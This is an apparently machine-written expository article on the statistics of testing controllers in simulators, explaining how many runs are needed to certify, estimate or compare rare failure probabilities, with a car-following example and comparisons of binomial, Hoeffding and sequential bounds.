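# The number of simulator queries needed to evaluate the safety of a controller

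## Testing a controller in a simulator

A controller is the part of a machine that observes its surroundings and chooses what the machine does next, such as the software that drives a car, lands a rocket or keeps a robot on its feet. Engineers used to derive controllers by hand from the physics. Many newer ones are neural networks that learn from examples or by trial and error. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) warn in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that such training generally does not guarantee how the controller will behave in edge cases.

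Anyone who wants to put such a controller in charge of a car needs to know how often it fails. Testing on public roads is slow and dangerous, so much of the testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes step by step how the car and its surroundings move. The tester connects the controller to the simulator, runs it many times, and examines the failures. A good controller rarely fails, and the rarer its failures, the more runs the tester needs to learn about them.

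### One run of a car-following test

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) test an automated car that follows a human-driven car for 60 seconds. Every 4 seconds, the simulator draws a new throttle setting for the human driver from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the previous setting, so each run uses 15 random numbers. The changes accumulate, and a few modest reductions in a row amount to hard braking.

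The automated car runs the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula common in traffic simulation. At every moment it sets the car's acceleration to

$$\max\left\{a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\,-d\right\},\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is its speed on an empty road (30 m/s), $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, $\Delta v$ is the rate at which that gap is closing, and $s^*$ is the target gap. The minimum distance $s_0$ is 2 metres, the time headway $T$ is 1.5 seconds, and the comfortable braking rate $b$ is 1.67 m/s². In one version of the car, the limits on acceleration and braking, $a$ and $d$, are both 2 m/s².

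For example, at 20 m/s, behind a car going equally fast, the target gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 metres. If the lead car slows to 10 m/s, the last term adds about 55 metres. With an actual gap of 60 metres, the expression in square brackets is then about −1.3. Multiplying by $a$ gives a braking rate of about 2.6 m/s², but the car can't brake harder than 2 m/s², and this limit is what makes crashes possible. In one crash that Arief and colleagues plot, the lead car slows repeatedly until it is braking harder than the follower can, and they collide 23 seconds into the run. Raising the limits to 4 m/s² makes crashes rarer, so testers can adjust how rare failures are by changing the limits.

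The *disturbance* is everything in a run that the controller does not choose, which here is the 15 random numbers. In other tests it might include sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of pedestrians. The *operating distribution* is the probability distribution of disturbances that the controller is expected to meet in use. Here it is the chain of 15 Gaussian draws. In practice, people write it down from expert knowledge or fit it to recorded data. A *query* is one complete run of the simulator with the controller in it. Here, the tester feeds in 15 numbers and gets back a minute of simulated driving.

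The tester judges that minute by a *safety score*, a number that measures how close the run came to failure. The natural score here is the smallest gap between the cars during the run. A *failure* is a run whose score passes a set *threshold*. Here the threshold is zero, and a gap below it means the cars have hit each other. The score depends on the application. For aircraft, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a near mid-air collision, in which two planes are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. For more complicated requirements, testers often write the rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, and use robustness as the score, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule.

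With these pieces in place, the failure probability is

$$p=\Pr\left[S(X)<\tau\right],$$

where $X$ is a disturbance drawn from the operating distribution, $S(X)$ the safety score of the resulting run and $\tau$ the threshold. (Some works flip the sign so that high scores are the dangerous ones. Nothing changes except the direction of the inequality.) It helps to picture the car-following test as a space with 15 dimensions, in which every point is one possible minute of the lead car's behaviour. Some region of that space consists of crashes. The operating distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over the whole space, and $p$ is the amount that lands in the crash region.

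So $p$ depends on both the controller and the operating distribution. The same car has a different failure probability behind calm drivers than behind erratic ones. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) states that its probability of a safe landing holds under an assumed distribution of operating conditions. It also treats each run as an independent toss of a biased coin, which is valid only if no run influences another. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing controllers that learned by trial and error, ensures this by resetting the simulator to a new random state before each run.

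### What a tester can claim

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. These tasks support quite different claims, though people sometimes confuse them.

A failure search, or falsification, looks for any disturbance that makes the controller fail. One failure is enough to claim that the controller can fail, and to show how. Engineers value this because they can replay the run and fix the fault. A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train an adversary to steer simulated ships into the path of a vessel with a collision-avoidance system, and they note that such a search does not formally prove correctness. According to a Stanford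 AI Lab blog post based on the survey, it is an open question how sure one can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

The failures that a search finds do not show how common failures are, because the search targets failures, perhaps in parts of the space that no real driver will ever reach. The usual search methods also cover only a limited part of the failure region, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

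Looking for the most likely failure brings the operating distribution in. Among all disturbances that cause a crash, the tester wants the one with the highest probability density. For the car-following test, let $z_1,\dots,z_{15}$ be the 15 throttle changes, each in units of its standard deviation. The density is then proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\sum z_i^2)$, so the most likely crash is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose, for illustration, that a total drop of six standard deviations causes a crash however the driver spreads it out. A single drop of six has a sum of squares of 36, while three drops of two have a sum of 12, which makes the three-step version about 160,000 times as likely in density. A search that ignored likelihood might well return the single violent jolt. The tester who finds the three-step version can say something more useful, namely that if this car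 crashes, gradual repeated braking ahead of it is a plausible way for it to happen. (With a black box, even that is only the likeliest failure found so far.)

The density of the most likely crash still doesn't measure how often the car crashes, because $p$ is the total probability of the whole crash region and not the density at one point. Two controllers can have the same most likely crash even if one fails only in a small region around it and the other fails across a large part of the space.

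Only the third task, estimating or bounding $p$, supports certification, which here means showing at a stated confidence that $p$ lies below a stated limit. An example is showing with 95% confidence that, under this operating distribution, fewer than one run in a million ends in a crash. An estimate gives a value for $p$ and a likely error, while a bound gives only a ceiling. A ceiling is often enough for approval, because an authority that sets a limit of one in a million has little interest in how far below it $p$ lies. Knowing $p$ doesn't tell engineers what goes wrong, which is one reason to combine the tasks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a single algorithm that searches for failures, looks for the most likely one and estimates the probability of failure.

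A controller can pass a modest number of random tests without a crash and still be unsafe, but such a result is commonly mistaken for proof of safety. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, argued that standard evaluation is so inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety. Crash-free tests do bound $p$, but the tightness of the bound depends entirely on the number of tests.

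### Black boxes and proofs

The tester does not need to know the driving formula to run the car-following test. If a neural network replaced the formula, the tester would still put in 15 numbers and get out the smallest gap. Testing that uses only inputs and outputs is called *black-box* testing. *White-box* testing also uses the system's internals, such as its equations, source code or network weights.

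A system may be a black box because its code is secret. A ship, for example, may combine engine, navigation and steering models from several suppliers, and Sitorus and colleagues describe how suppliers deliver these models as compiled code to protect their intellectual property. Corso and colleagues also apply the term to any system too complex to reason about explicitly, including large neural networks. A tester can read every one of a network's several million weights and still not know whether the car it controls will stop.

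White-box access allows formal verification, the mathematical analysis of every possible behaviour of a system, which can sometimes prove that no disturbance in a given set causes a failure. In that case $p$ is zero for that set, at least in the model, and does not need to be estimated by sampling. Brute-force testing cannot replace such a proof. Trying just ten values for each of the 15 throttle settings would take $10^{15}$ queries, about 13 million years at 0.4 seconds each, and would leave the values between the grid points unchecked.

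Proofs are seldom available, though, for a whole learned controller in a rich environment. Sometimes the claim to be proved is false. The car-following controller does crash under some disturbances, so we can only ask how probable those disturbances are. More generally, Corso and colleagues point out that for many such systems nobody can design a version that never violates its safety requirement.

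When the controller might really be safe, the obstacle to proving it is scale. Elimelech and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it can ever reach an unsafe state, so practical tools handle restricted cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, who organise the annual contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks, still call the task an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). One of their test networks has 138 million parameters, but the property to prove there is only that small changes to the pixels of a given picture do not change its label. Most of the contest's properties likewise concern a network by itself. Whether a car crashes depends on a loop that may run for a minute, in which each output of the network moves the car and so changes the network's next input. *Vancomycert*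 (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, also reports that proofs about an isolated network cannot establish that the full loop stays safe over time, and that tools that do follow the loop work only over limited periods because their approximation errors compound from step to step.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents a solver for proving properties of neural controllers in a loop with the machines they control. One of its problems closely resembles the car-following test. A network with five layers of 20 units follows a braking car, and the solver proves in half a second that it keeps a safe distance from every starting state in a small box. An older solver takes 111 seconds. However, the proof covers only 5 seconds of driving and assumes one fixed braking pattern instead of a random one. On a quadrotor drone with 12 state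 variables, none of the six tools compared completes a proof. The paper also tests an emergency-braking system that uses a camera, with a second neural network standing in for the camera images. The state is just distance and speed, which earlier researchers had divided into 10,000 cells, and the new solver leaves 2,752 of those cells undecided. Proof tools are improving quickly, but they are still far from able to handle a camera-driven car in traffic, so testers of such systems run the simulator instead.

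### What a query costs and what it returns

Testers usually measure how much computation an evaluation needs by counting queries, because the simulator tends to use most of the computing time. Drawing 15 Gaussian numbers before a run and checking afterward whether a gap fell below zero take almost no time. The run itself takes much longer, even in the simple car-following test, where Arief and colleagues report about 400 seconds in total for an evaluation with 1,000 runs. A simulator that has to generate sensor readings for a whole street scene at every step can be far slower. Counting queries also lets people compare methods tested on different computers.

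Counting only full simulator runs is an imperfect measure of computation. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also counts simulator queries and excludes evaluations of its own learned model, but a single run can use several queries, so its counts are not directly comparable with counts of full runs. Elimelech and colleagues change an earlier run slightly and simulate only the part that differs, and a count of full runs would miss the computation this saves. If the simulator is very fast, choosing the next disturbance can take more computation than the simulation.

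Queries also differ in what they return, which determines the methods a tester can use. In the landing study, each run returns one bit, safe or unsafe. With only that bit, a car-following run that missed a crash by ten centimetres gives the same result as one that never came within 40 metres. The tester can still count failures or train a classifier to guess where the crash region lies. If the simulator returns the safety score, the tester can also rank the safe runs and concentrate on disturbances like those that came closest to a crash. Most search methods do this, and multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare failure through a series of stricter thresholds, relies on it.

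Some simulators let the tester see the full state of the scene partway through a run, or restart from it. Path-planning methods use this access to grow a tree of partial runs, typically by choosing disturbances that lead to situations the tree has not yet reached. At the other extreme, the Stanford AI Lab post describes testers who found failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system without access to the simulator's state. They could influence a run only by choosing the seed of the simulator's random number generator.

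The most informative simulators return gradients. In the car-following test, these would be 15 extra numbers per run, each showing how much the smallest gap would change if one of the throttle settings changed slightly. A search can then look for a crash by changing the settings in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest. But the tester must be able to differentiate through both the simulator and the controller, which rules out a true black box, and safety scores often have kinks where the gradient jumps.

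Naive Monte Carlo is the least demanding method because it needs only a pass or fail result from each run. The tester draws disturbances from the operating distribution, runs the simulator on each and reports the share of failures. The procedure is the same whether the controller is a ten-line formula or a network with a billion weights. If the failure probability $p$ is one in ten, a hundred runs will produce about ten failures and a rough estimate of $p$. If $p$ is one in a hundred million, even a million runs have about a 99% chance of producing none. The number of queries needed therefore grows as $p$ shrinks.

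## How many queries it takes to certify a controller by counting failures

Suppose an authority will approve the car-following controller only if fewer than one run in a million ends in a crash. With naive Monte Carlo and independent runs, the number of queries depends on what the tester wants to know. Showing that the controller meets the limit takes at least about 3 million queries. Measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million. Showing that a second controller fails half as often takes about 47 million runs of each controller. Choosing the wrong formula can increase the 3 million queries to more than a trillion.

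### Showing that failures are rarer than a limit

Suppose a controller should be rejected if its probability of crashing in a run is one in a million or more. A controller exactly at this limit, with crash probability $p = 10^{-6}$, completes $n$ runs without a crash with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a thousand runs this is 99.9%, so a thousand clean runs are almost no evidence that a controller is below the limit. For 3 million runs it is 5%, so a tester who requires 3 million clean runs will approve a controller at or above the limit at most 5% of the time.

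In general, let $\delta$ be the chance of wrongful approval that the authority tolerates, so that the confidence is $1-\delta$. With $p$ as the limit, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)=\ln 20\approx 3$, so the tester needs about $3/p$ runs without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of one in a million, the exact number is 2,995,731. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) applies the same rule to ordinary software and gets three billion executions for a limit of one in a billion.

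Raising the confidence level adds fewer runs than tightening the limit. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of runs from 3 million to 4.6 million, and 99.9% takes 6.9 million. A limit ten times stricter always takes ten times as many runs. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on $p$ requires one run fewer.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives a looser version of the rule, that at least $1/\epsilon$ runs are needed to be confident that the failure rate is below $\epsilon$. This is correct as a minimum, but $1/\epsilon$ runs without a failure give only 63% confidence. Appendix A of the paper also wrongly puts the chance of seeing no failure in $2/p$ runs at more than 50%. The correct figure is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, and the chance falls below 50% after about $0.69/p$ runs.

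What if the controller crashes once during the 3 million runs? The tester can still certify it, but needs more runs. The general condition is that a controller exactly at the limit would produce $k$ or fewer failures with probability at most $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}\le\delta.$$

When $k=0$, this condition reduces to the earlier formula. One failure raises the requirement to about $4.7/p$ runs, and two failures raise it to $6.3/p$. Solving the condition for $p$ instead of $n$ gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest failure probability that is still plausible given the results. *CORE-RL* uses this bound because it holds for every sample size, whereas the textbook interval based on the bell curve badly understates the uncertainty when $p$ is close to zero. The bell-curve interval is worst when no run fails, because it then has zero width, even after only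 ten runs.

Good controllers often fail the zero-failure test. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which concerns machine-learning systems that can decline to answer, points out that a tester can calculate the chance of passing in advance by putting the system's true error rate into the binomial formula. A controller that crashes on average once in 3 million runs, three times better than the limit, has a probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of completing 3 million runs without a crash, so it fails the test about 63% of the time. A controller ten times better than the limit still fails 26% of the time, and a controller has to be about 58 times better than the limit to pass 95% of the time.

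The remedy is to plan for some failures. If the tester decides in advance how many to allow, and runs enough queries to keep wrongful approvals at 5%, the chances for the three-times-better controller improve:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a limit of one in a million | Chance that a controller three times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 37% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 53% |
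| 2 | 6.3 million | 65% |
| 4 | 9.2 million | 81% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 97% |

So 3 million is the minimum, and a developer whose controller is good but not superb should budget for about 10 million.

These figures apply to one controller tested once. If engineers see a crash, fix the fault and test again, they must start the count over because the earlier clean runs tested a different controller. Repeated attempts also reduce the confidence. If a team submits ten versions whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, each with a fresh 3 million runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

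### Measuring the failure probability

An authority may want a value for $p$ and not just a ceiling, for instance to add up the risks of many components. In the naive estimate, each run contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average over $n$ runs has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

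Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) use this formula in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to explain why naive Monte Carlo is too slow for a driver-assistance system. A relative error of 10% takes about $100/p$ runs, or 100 million when $p$ is one in a million. Equivalently, when failures are rare, the relative error is one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so a hundred failures give 10% and four give 50%. Reaching 1% takes ten thousand failures, or ten billion runs at the same $p$.

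The 10% here is a typical error, and about a third of such estimates miss by more. Getting within 10% of the truth 95% of the time takes about $384/p$ runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses a much looser standard, that an estimate lie within a factor of three of the truth, which takes about $5/p$ runs at 95% confidence.

Naive Monte Carlo is unbiased, but its estimates are useless when there are too few runs. Suppose a tester makes 100,000 runs of a controller that fails once in a million. About 90% of the time, the tester sees no failures and estimates a failure rate of zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least one in 100,000, which is at least ten times the true rate. The average of many testers' estimates would approach the true rate, but no single estimate would be close to it.

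The formula is also circular, because choosing $n$ requires knowing $p$. *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation* (Dagum, Karp and colleagues, 1995) addresses the general problem of estimating an average when all we know in advance is that each observation lies between 0 and 1. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) explains how their idea works for pass-or-fail outcomes. The tester fixes the number of failures $k$, rather than the number of runs, and keeps running the simulator until $k$ failures have occurred.

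The wait for each failure averages $1/p$ runs, with a standard deviation of about $1/p$. The average of $k$ waits therefore has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ whatever $p$ is. The tester can choose $k$ from the desired accuracy alone, and then estimate $p$ as $k-1$ divided by the total number of runs. (Subtracting one corrects for the last run always being a failure.) The expected number of runs is $k/p$, so the evaluation runs longer for more reliable controllers, and the tester doesn't have to guess beforehand how reliable the controller is.

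For an error of at most 10% with 99% confidence, the original formula for $k$ requires 1,676 failures. Huber's improved version needs 661. It assigns each run a random waiting time, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and records the total time until the $k$-th failure. The distribution of the relative error is then the same for every $p$, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient $k$ directly. The bell-curve approximation gives 664 without a guarantee, so the guarantee requires essentially no extra failures. But at a failure probability of one in a million, observing 661 failures still takes about 661 million runs.

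A better stopping rule will not reduce the number of runs much. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) proved matching upper and lower bounds for estimating the probability of a rare event from independent pass-or-fail outcomes. For small relative errors, the average number of runs has to be about $1/(\varepsilon^2p)$, even if the tester can decide after every run whether to continue. Reducing it substantially requires information beyond pass and fail, or a different way of choosing the disturbances. The stopping rule is also awkward for very safe controllers because it never stops if $p$ is zero. In practice, the tester sets a maximum number of runs and reports an upper bound on $p$ if too few failures have occurred by then.

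### Comparing two controllers

Developers often want to know only whether the new version of a controller is safer than the old one. This comparison takes more simulator queries than certification, even though it requires neither an exact failure rate nor an official limit.

Suppose the old controller fails with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $p/2$, and the tester runs each of them $n$ times. The difference between the two estimates averages $p/2$. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, about $(p+p/2)/n=1.5p/n$. A common standard for such experiments is 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. To meet both, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times its standard error:

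$$\frac{p}{2}=2.80\sqrt{\frac{1.5\,p}{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{47}{p}.$$

If the old controller fails once in a million runs, the comparison takes 47 million runs of each controller, or 94 million in all. On average, the old controller fails 47 times and the new one between 23 and 24 times. With much smaller counts, chance alone would often produce a gap of this relative size.

Halving the failure rate is a large improvement for one software update. If the new version removes only a tenth of the failures, the same calculation gives about $1{,}490/p$ runs per controller, or 1.5 billion. A tester with a small budget may see no failures from either controller and have no basis for choosing between them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 36 of 50 versions of a walking-robot controller showed no failures and so could not be ranked against each other.

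In a simulator, unlike on the road, the tester can give both controllers exactly the same disturbances, such as the same 15 throttle changes by the lead driver, and look only at the runs where the outcomes differ. How much this saves depends on how the failures overlap. In the best case, the new controller fails only on disturbances that also make the old one fail, and about $16/p$ disturbances are enough. Each disturbance takes two queries, so the total falls from 94 million to about 32 million. If the two controllers fail on entirely different disturbances, there is no saving. In both cases the number of runs grows as $1/p$.

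### How a careless bound squares the cost

All the numbers so far are proportional to $1/p$. Some published calculations are proportional to $1/p^2$ instead, and the usual reason is Hoeffding's inequality. This is a standard result about averages of independent observations that lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average exceeds the observed one by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

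A tester who has seen no failures and wants this margin to be at most $p$ needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2p^2}$$

runs. For one in a million at 95% confidence, that is 1.5 trillion, compared with 3 million by the rule of three. Both calculations are valid, and they use the same clean record to support the same claim. One of them just demands 500,000 times as much evidence.

Hoeffding's inequality wastes runs because it allows for the largest possible variance. To estimate an average within a margin $m$, a tester needs a number of runs roughly proportional to the variance of one observation divided by $m^2$. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, including a fair coin, whose variance is ¼, so with a margin of $p$ it requires a number of runs proportional to $1/p^2$. A rare failure with probability $p$ has a variance of only about $p$, which reduces the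 number needed to something proportional to $p/p^2$, or $1/p$. Hoeffding's inequality therefore loses little when $p$ is near one half, but its disadvantage grows in proportion to $1/p$ as failures become rarer.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (April 2026) propose a certification scheme in which an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the developer shows by sampling that the system meets it. Their example is the vision system of an automatic emergency brake, with a limit of $10^{-9}$ borrowed from aviation. They recommend calculating the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about $2.3\times10^{18}$ samples for 99% confidence. The clean-record formula would require 4.6 billion, which is 500 million times fewer.

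Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative" and that developers might have to abandon systems that are safe enough. At this limit, the bounds require more samples than anyone could collect. Their method averages a failure probability estimated separately for each image, so the binomial formula does not apply to it directly.

Appendix A of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* also uses Hoeffding's inequality. It considers a car for which a crash is $10^8$ times as bad as an ordinary trip is good, and concludes that measuring the average outcome to a fixed accuracy takes $10^{16}$ times as many trips as it would if a crash were only as bad as an ordinary trip is good. If the car crashes once in $10^8$ trips, a bound based on the actual variance would give a factor closer to $10^8$. The paper's main point, that random testing is bad at finding rare disasters, still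 holds.

Better bounds are easy to find. For plain pass-or-fail results, the exact binomial bound is the natural choice, and any statistics package will compute it. When each run returns a number between 0 and 1 instead, the tester can use an empirical Bernstein bound, which works for the same wide class of observations as Hoeffding's but replaces the worst-case variance with the variance in the data. One common version is

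$$\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the observed average and $\hat V$ the observed variance. After a clean record both are zero, only the last term remains, and the tester needs about $8.6/p$ runs at 95% confidence. That is nearly three times the exact binomial figure, but the growth is back to $1/p$.

The table below gives results for failure probabilities $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a billion. In the second and last columns, $p$ is the limit to certify at 95% confidence with no failures seen. In the third column, $p$ is the true failure probability. In the fourth, $p$ is the failure probability of the worse of two controllers, and the number shown is for each controller.

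| $p$ | Certify, no failures ($3/p$) | Estimate to 10% relative error ($100/p$) | Detect a halved failure rate ($47/p$ each) | Certify with Hoeffding ($1.5/p^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 100,000 | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 1 million | 470,000 | 150 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 10 million | 4.7 million | 15 billion |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 100 million | 47 million | 1.5 trillion |
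| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 1 billion | 470 million | 150 trillion |
| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 10 billion | 4.7 billion | $1.5\times10^{16}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 100 billion | 47 billion | $1.5\times10^{18}$ |

### Stopping when the results look good

A tester facing millions of runs will want to check the results along the way and stop as soon as they are convincing. The certification formulas above do not allow this. Ray and Thakkar stress that a classical interval is valid only for a sample size chosen before looking at the data.

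Suppose the tester plans 3 million runs, sees one crash, and extends the test to 4.7 million, the number that would have been right if the plan had allowed one failure from the start. If a second crash occurs during the extension, the tester extends the test again to 6.3 million. A controller exactly at the limit now has three chances to pass. Its probability of wrongful approval is 5% at the first test length, 7.6% by the second and 9.4% by the third.

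A sequential test accounts for the repeated looks. The idea goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s, and a simple version keeps a running tally of the evidence. The tester picks a limit $p_0$ and a lower value $p_1$ that the controller might plausibly achieve, say a third of the limit. The tally starts at 1. Every clean run multiplies it by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$, which is slightly more than 1, and every failure multiplies it by $p_1/p_0$, here one third. The tester approves the controller if the tally reaches 20.

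For a controller at the limit or worse, the expected value of the tally never rises above its starting value of 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more at any given point, and Ville's inequality extends this bound to the chance that the tally *ever* reaches 20. So the tester can check the tally after every run, pause the test or extend it indefinitely, and the chance of wrongly approving the controller stays at or below 5%.

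With a limit of one in a million, the tally reaches 20 after about 4.5 million runs if there are no crashes, and each crash adds about 1.65 million runs. A controller three times better than the limit is sure to pass eventually, after about 10 million runs on average, whereas a fixed plan of 9.2 million runs would have rejected it 19% of the time. The drawback of this flexibility is that a flawless controller needs 4.5 million runs instead of 3 million. Choosing a smaller $p_1$ reduces that number, but each crash then lowers the tally more.

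Ray and Thakkar get the same freedom from a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. They use an empirical Bernstein version, which also adapts to the small variance of rare failures.

Checking the results early saves the most runs when the controller is bad. A controller that crashes at ten times the allowed rate will typically crash twice within the first 200,000 runs. A controller at the limit would crash that often less than 2% of the time, so the tester can already send the bad controller back to the engineers.

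There is no such shortcut for a good controller. A rule that approves after 2 million clean runs would wrongly approve a controller exactly at the limit 14% of the time, because such a controller has a clean record that long with probability $e^{-2}$. The same argument applies to any rule that uses only passes and failures on disturbances drawn from the operating distribution. At 95% confidence, such a rule must require at least $3/p$ clean runs.

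### What the number of runs does not depend on

These formulas contain no terms for the controller or the disturbance. If the car-following test also drew the weather, the road surface and the behaviour of 50 pedestrians, it might use thousands of random numbers per run instead of 15, but naive Monte Carlo would still need 3 million runs without a crash. The crash region can have any shape, or consist of many separate pieces, because only its total probability matters. The simulations can also run in parallel, since none depends on the result of another. Few other methods have so few requirements, and testers often use naive Monte Carlo to check the results of faster methods.

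Control engineers came to value this property in the 1990s because they wanted to know whether a controller would still work if the machine's mass, stiffness or other parameters differed from their design values. Computing the exact worst case is often intractable, and the computation needed can grow very quickly with the number of uncertain parameters. In 1997, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene showed in *Probabilistic robustness analysis* how many random samples would suffice instead. The number is the same as in the zero-failure test, and they remark that it is much smaller than classical results had required.

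A version of this method that uses the safety score gives the tester slightly more information from the same number of queries. Suppose that in 3 million runs of the car-following test the smallest gap between the cars is 1.2 metres. The tester can then claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in a million brings the cars closer than 1.2 metres. The tester doesn't need to choose this threshold beforehand, because it is the smallest gap observed in the runs.

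Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, extended the approach to tests that allow $m$ failures. They proved that it is enough to take

$$n\ge\frac{1}{p}\left(m+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\sqrt{2m\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

With $m=0$, this reduces to the rule of three. With one failure, it gives $6.4/p$ queries at 95% confidence, somewhat more than the exact $4.7/p$, but the formula is simple enough to compute by hand.

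The same binomial sum appears in the *scenario approach*, a method for making design decisions from random samples. An engineer draws $n$ disturbances and finds the best design that handles all of them. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, adapt the central theorem to testing. If the problem is convex (roughly, if blending two acceptable designs always gives another acceptable one) and the design has $d$ adjustable numbers, then the chance that it fails on more than a share $p$ of new disturbances is at most

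$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Akella and colleagues adjust only one number, a bound on the safety score, so $d=1$ and the sum reduces to $(1-p)^n$. They tested this on three known distributions, using 5,000 samples each time and risk levels from 1% to 0.1%, and all 360 bounds held.

This sum is identical to the one for certifying after $k$ failures when $k=d-1$. Adjusting two numbers to fit the test runs therefore requires as many runs as certifying after one failure, $4.7/p$, and adjusting ten requires as many as certifying after nine, about $15.7/p$. The number of runs depends on how many numbers the engineer tunes on the test data, but still not on the dimension of the disturbance. A neural network has far too many weights for this to be practical, and its training is not convex, so the result wouldn't apply anyway. Its developers have to keep the training runs and the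 certification runs separate, or use a method that accounts for the overlap.

*Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (2026) presents a method that does account for it. The algorithm improves a controller in stages, in this case for a simulated spacecraft landing, and certifies it with the same data. It used 600 simulated descents to certify, at 99.9% confidence, that the controller would break its constraints less than 5% of the time. The controller broke them in 3.1% of 1,000 new descents. The algorithm's initial controller, also designed for a 5% limit, broke them 9.6% of the time. A few hundred runs were enough because the limit was 5%, 50,000 times looser than one in a million.

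## What this costs in time, and which evaluations it blocks

The computing time for an evaluation is the number of queries times the time per run. If a run takes one minute on one processor, certifying that a controller fails at most once in 100,000 runs takes 208 days, and measuring a failure probability of that size to within 10% takes 19 years. The fastest driving simulators of 2026 can cut the 208 days to less than three hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. Evaluations are still impractical for much rarer failures, especially if the controller is slow or changes every week.

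### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 runs

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 paper from the AI company DeepMind, measured how long such evaluations take. Its main test case was a simulated humanoid that only had to stay standing. Each run started from a random standing pose, and a fall counted as a failure. The controller was a neural network trained for just under 300,000 runs, which took eight hours on 32 processors and a GPU. After training, a typical controller fell about once in 110,000 runs.

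A tester needs about 330,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. That is more runs than the training took. Testers usually do far fewer, and with 10,000 runs, they have a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 510,000 runs. The reference value for checking such estimates came from 20 million runs of the controller and was still uncertain by up to 20%.

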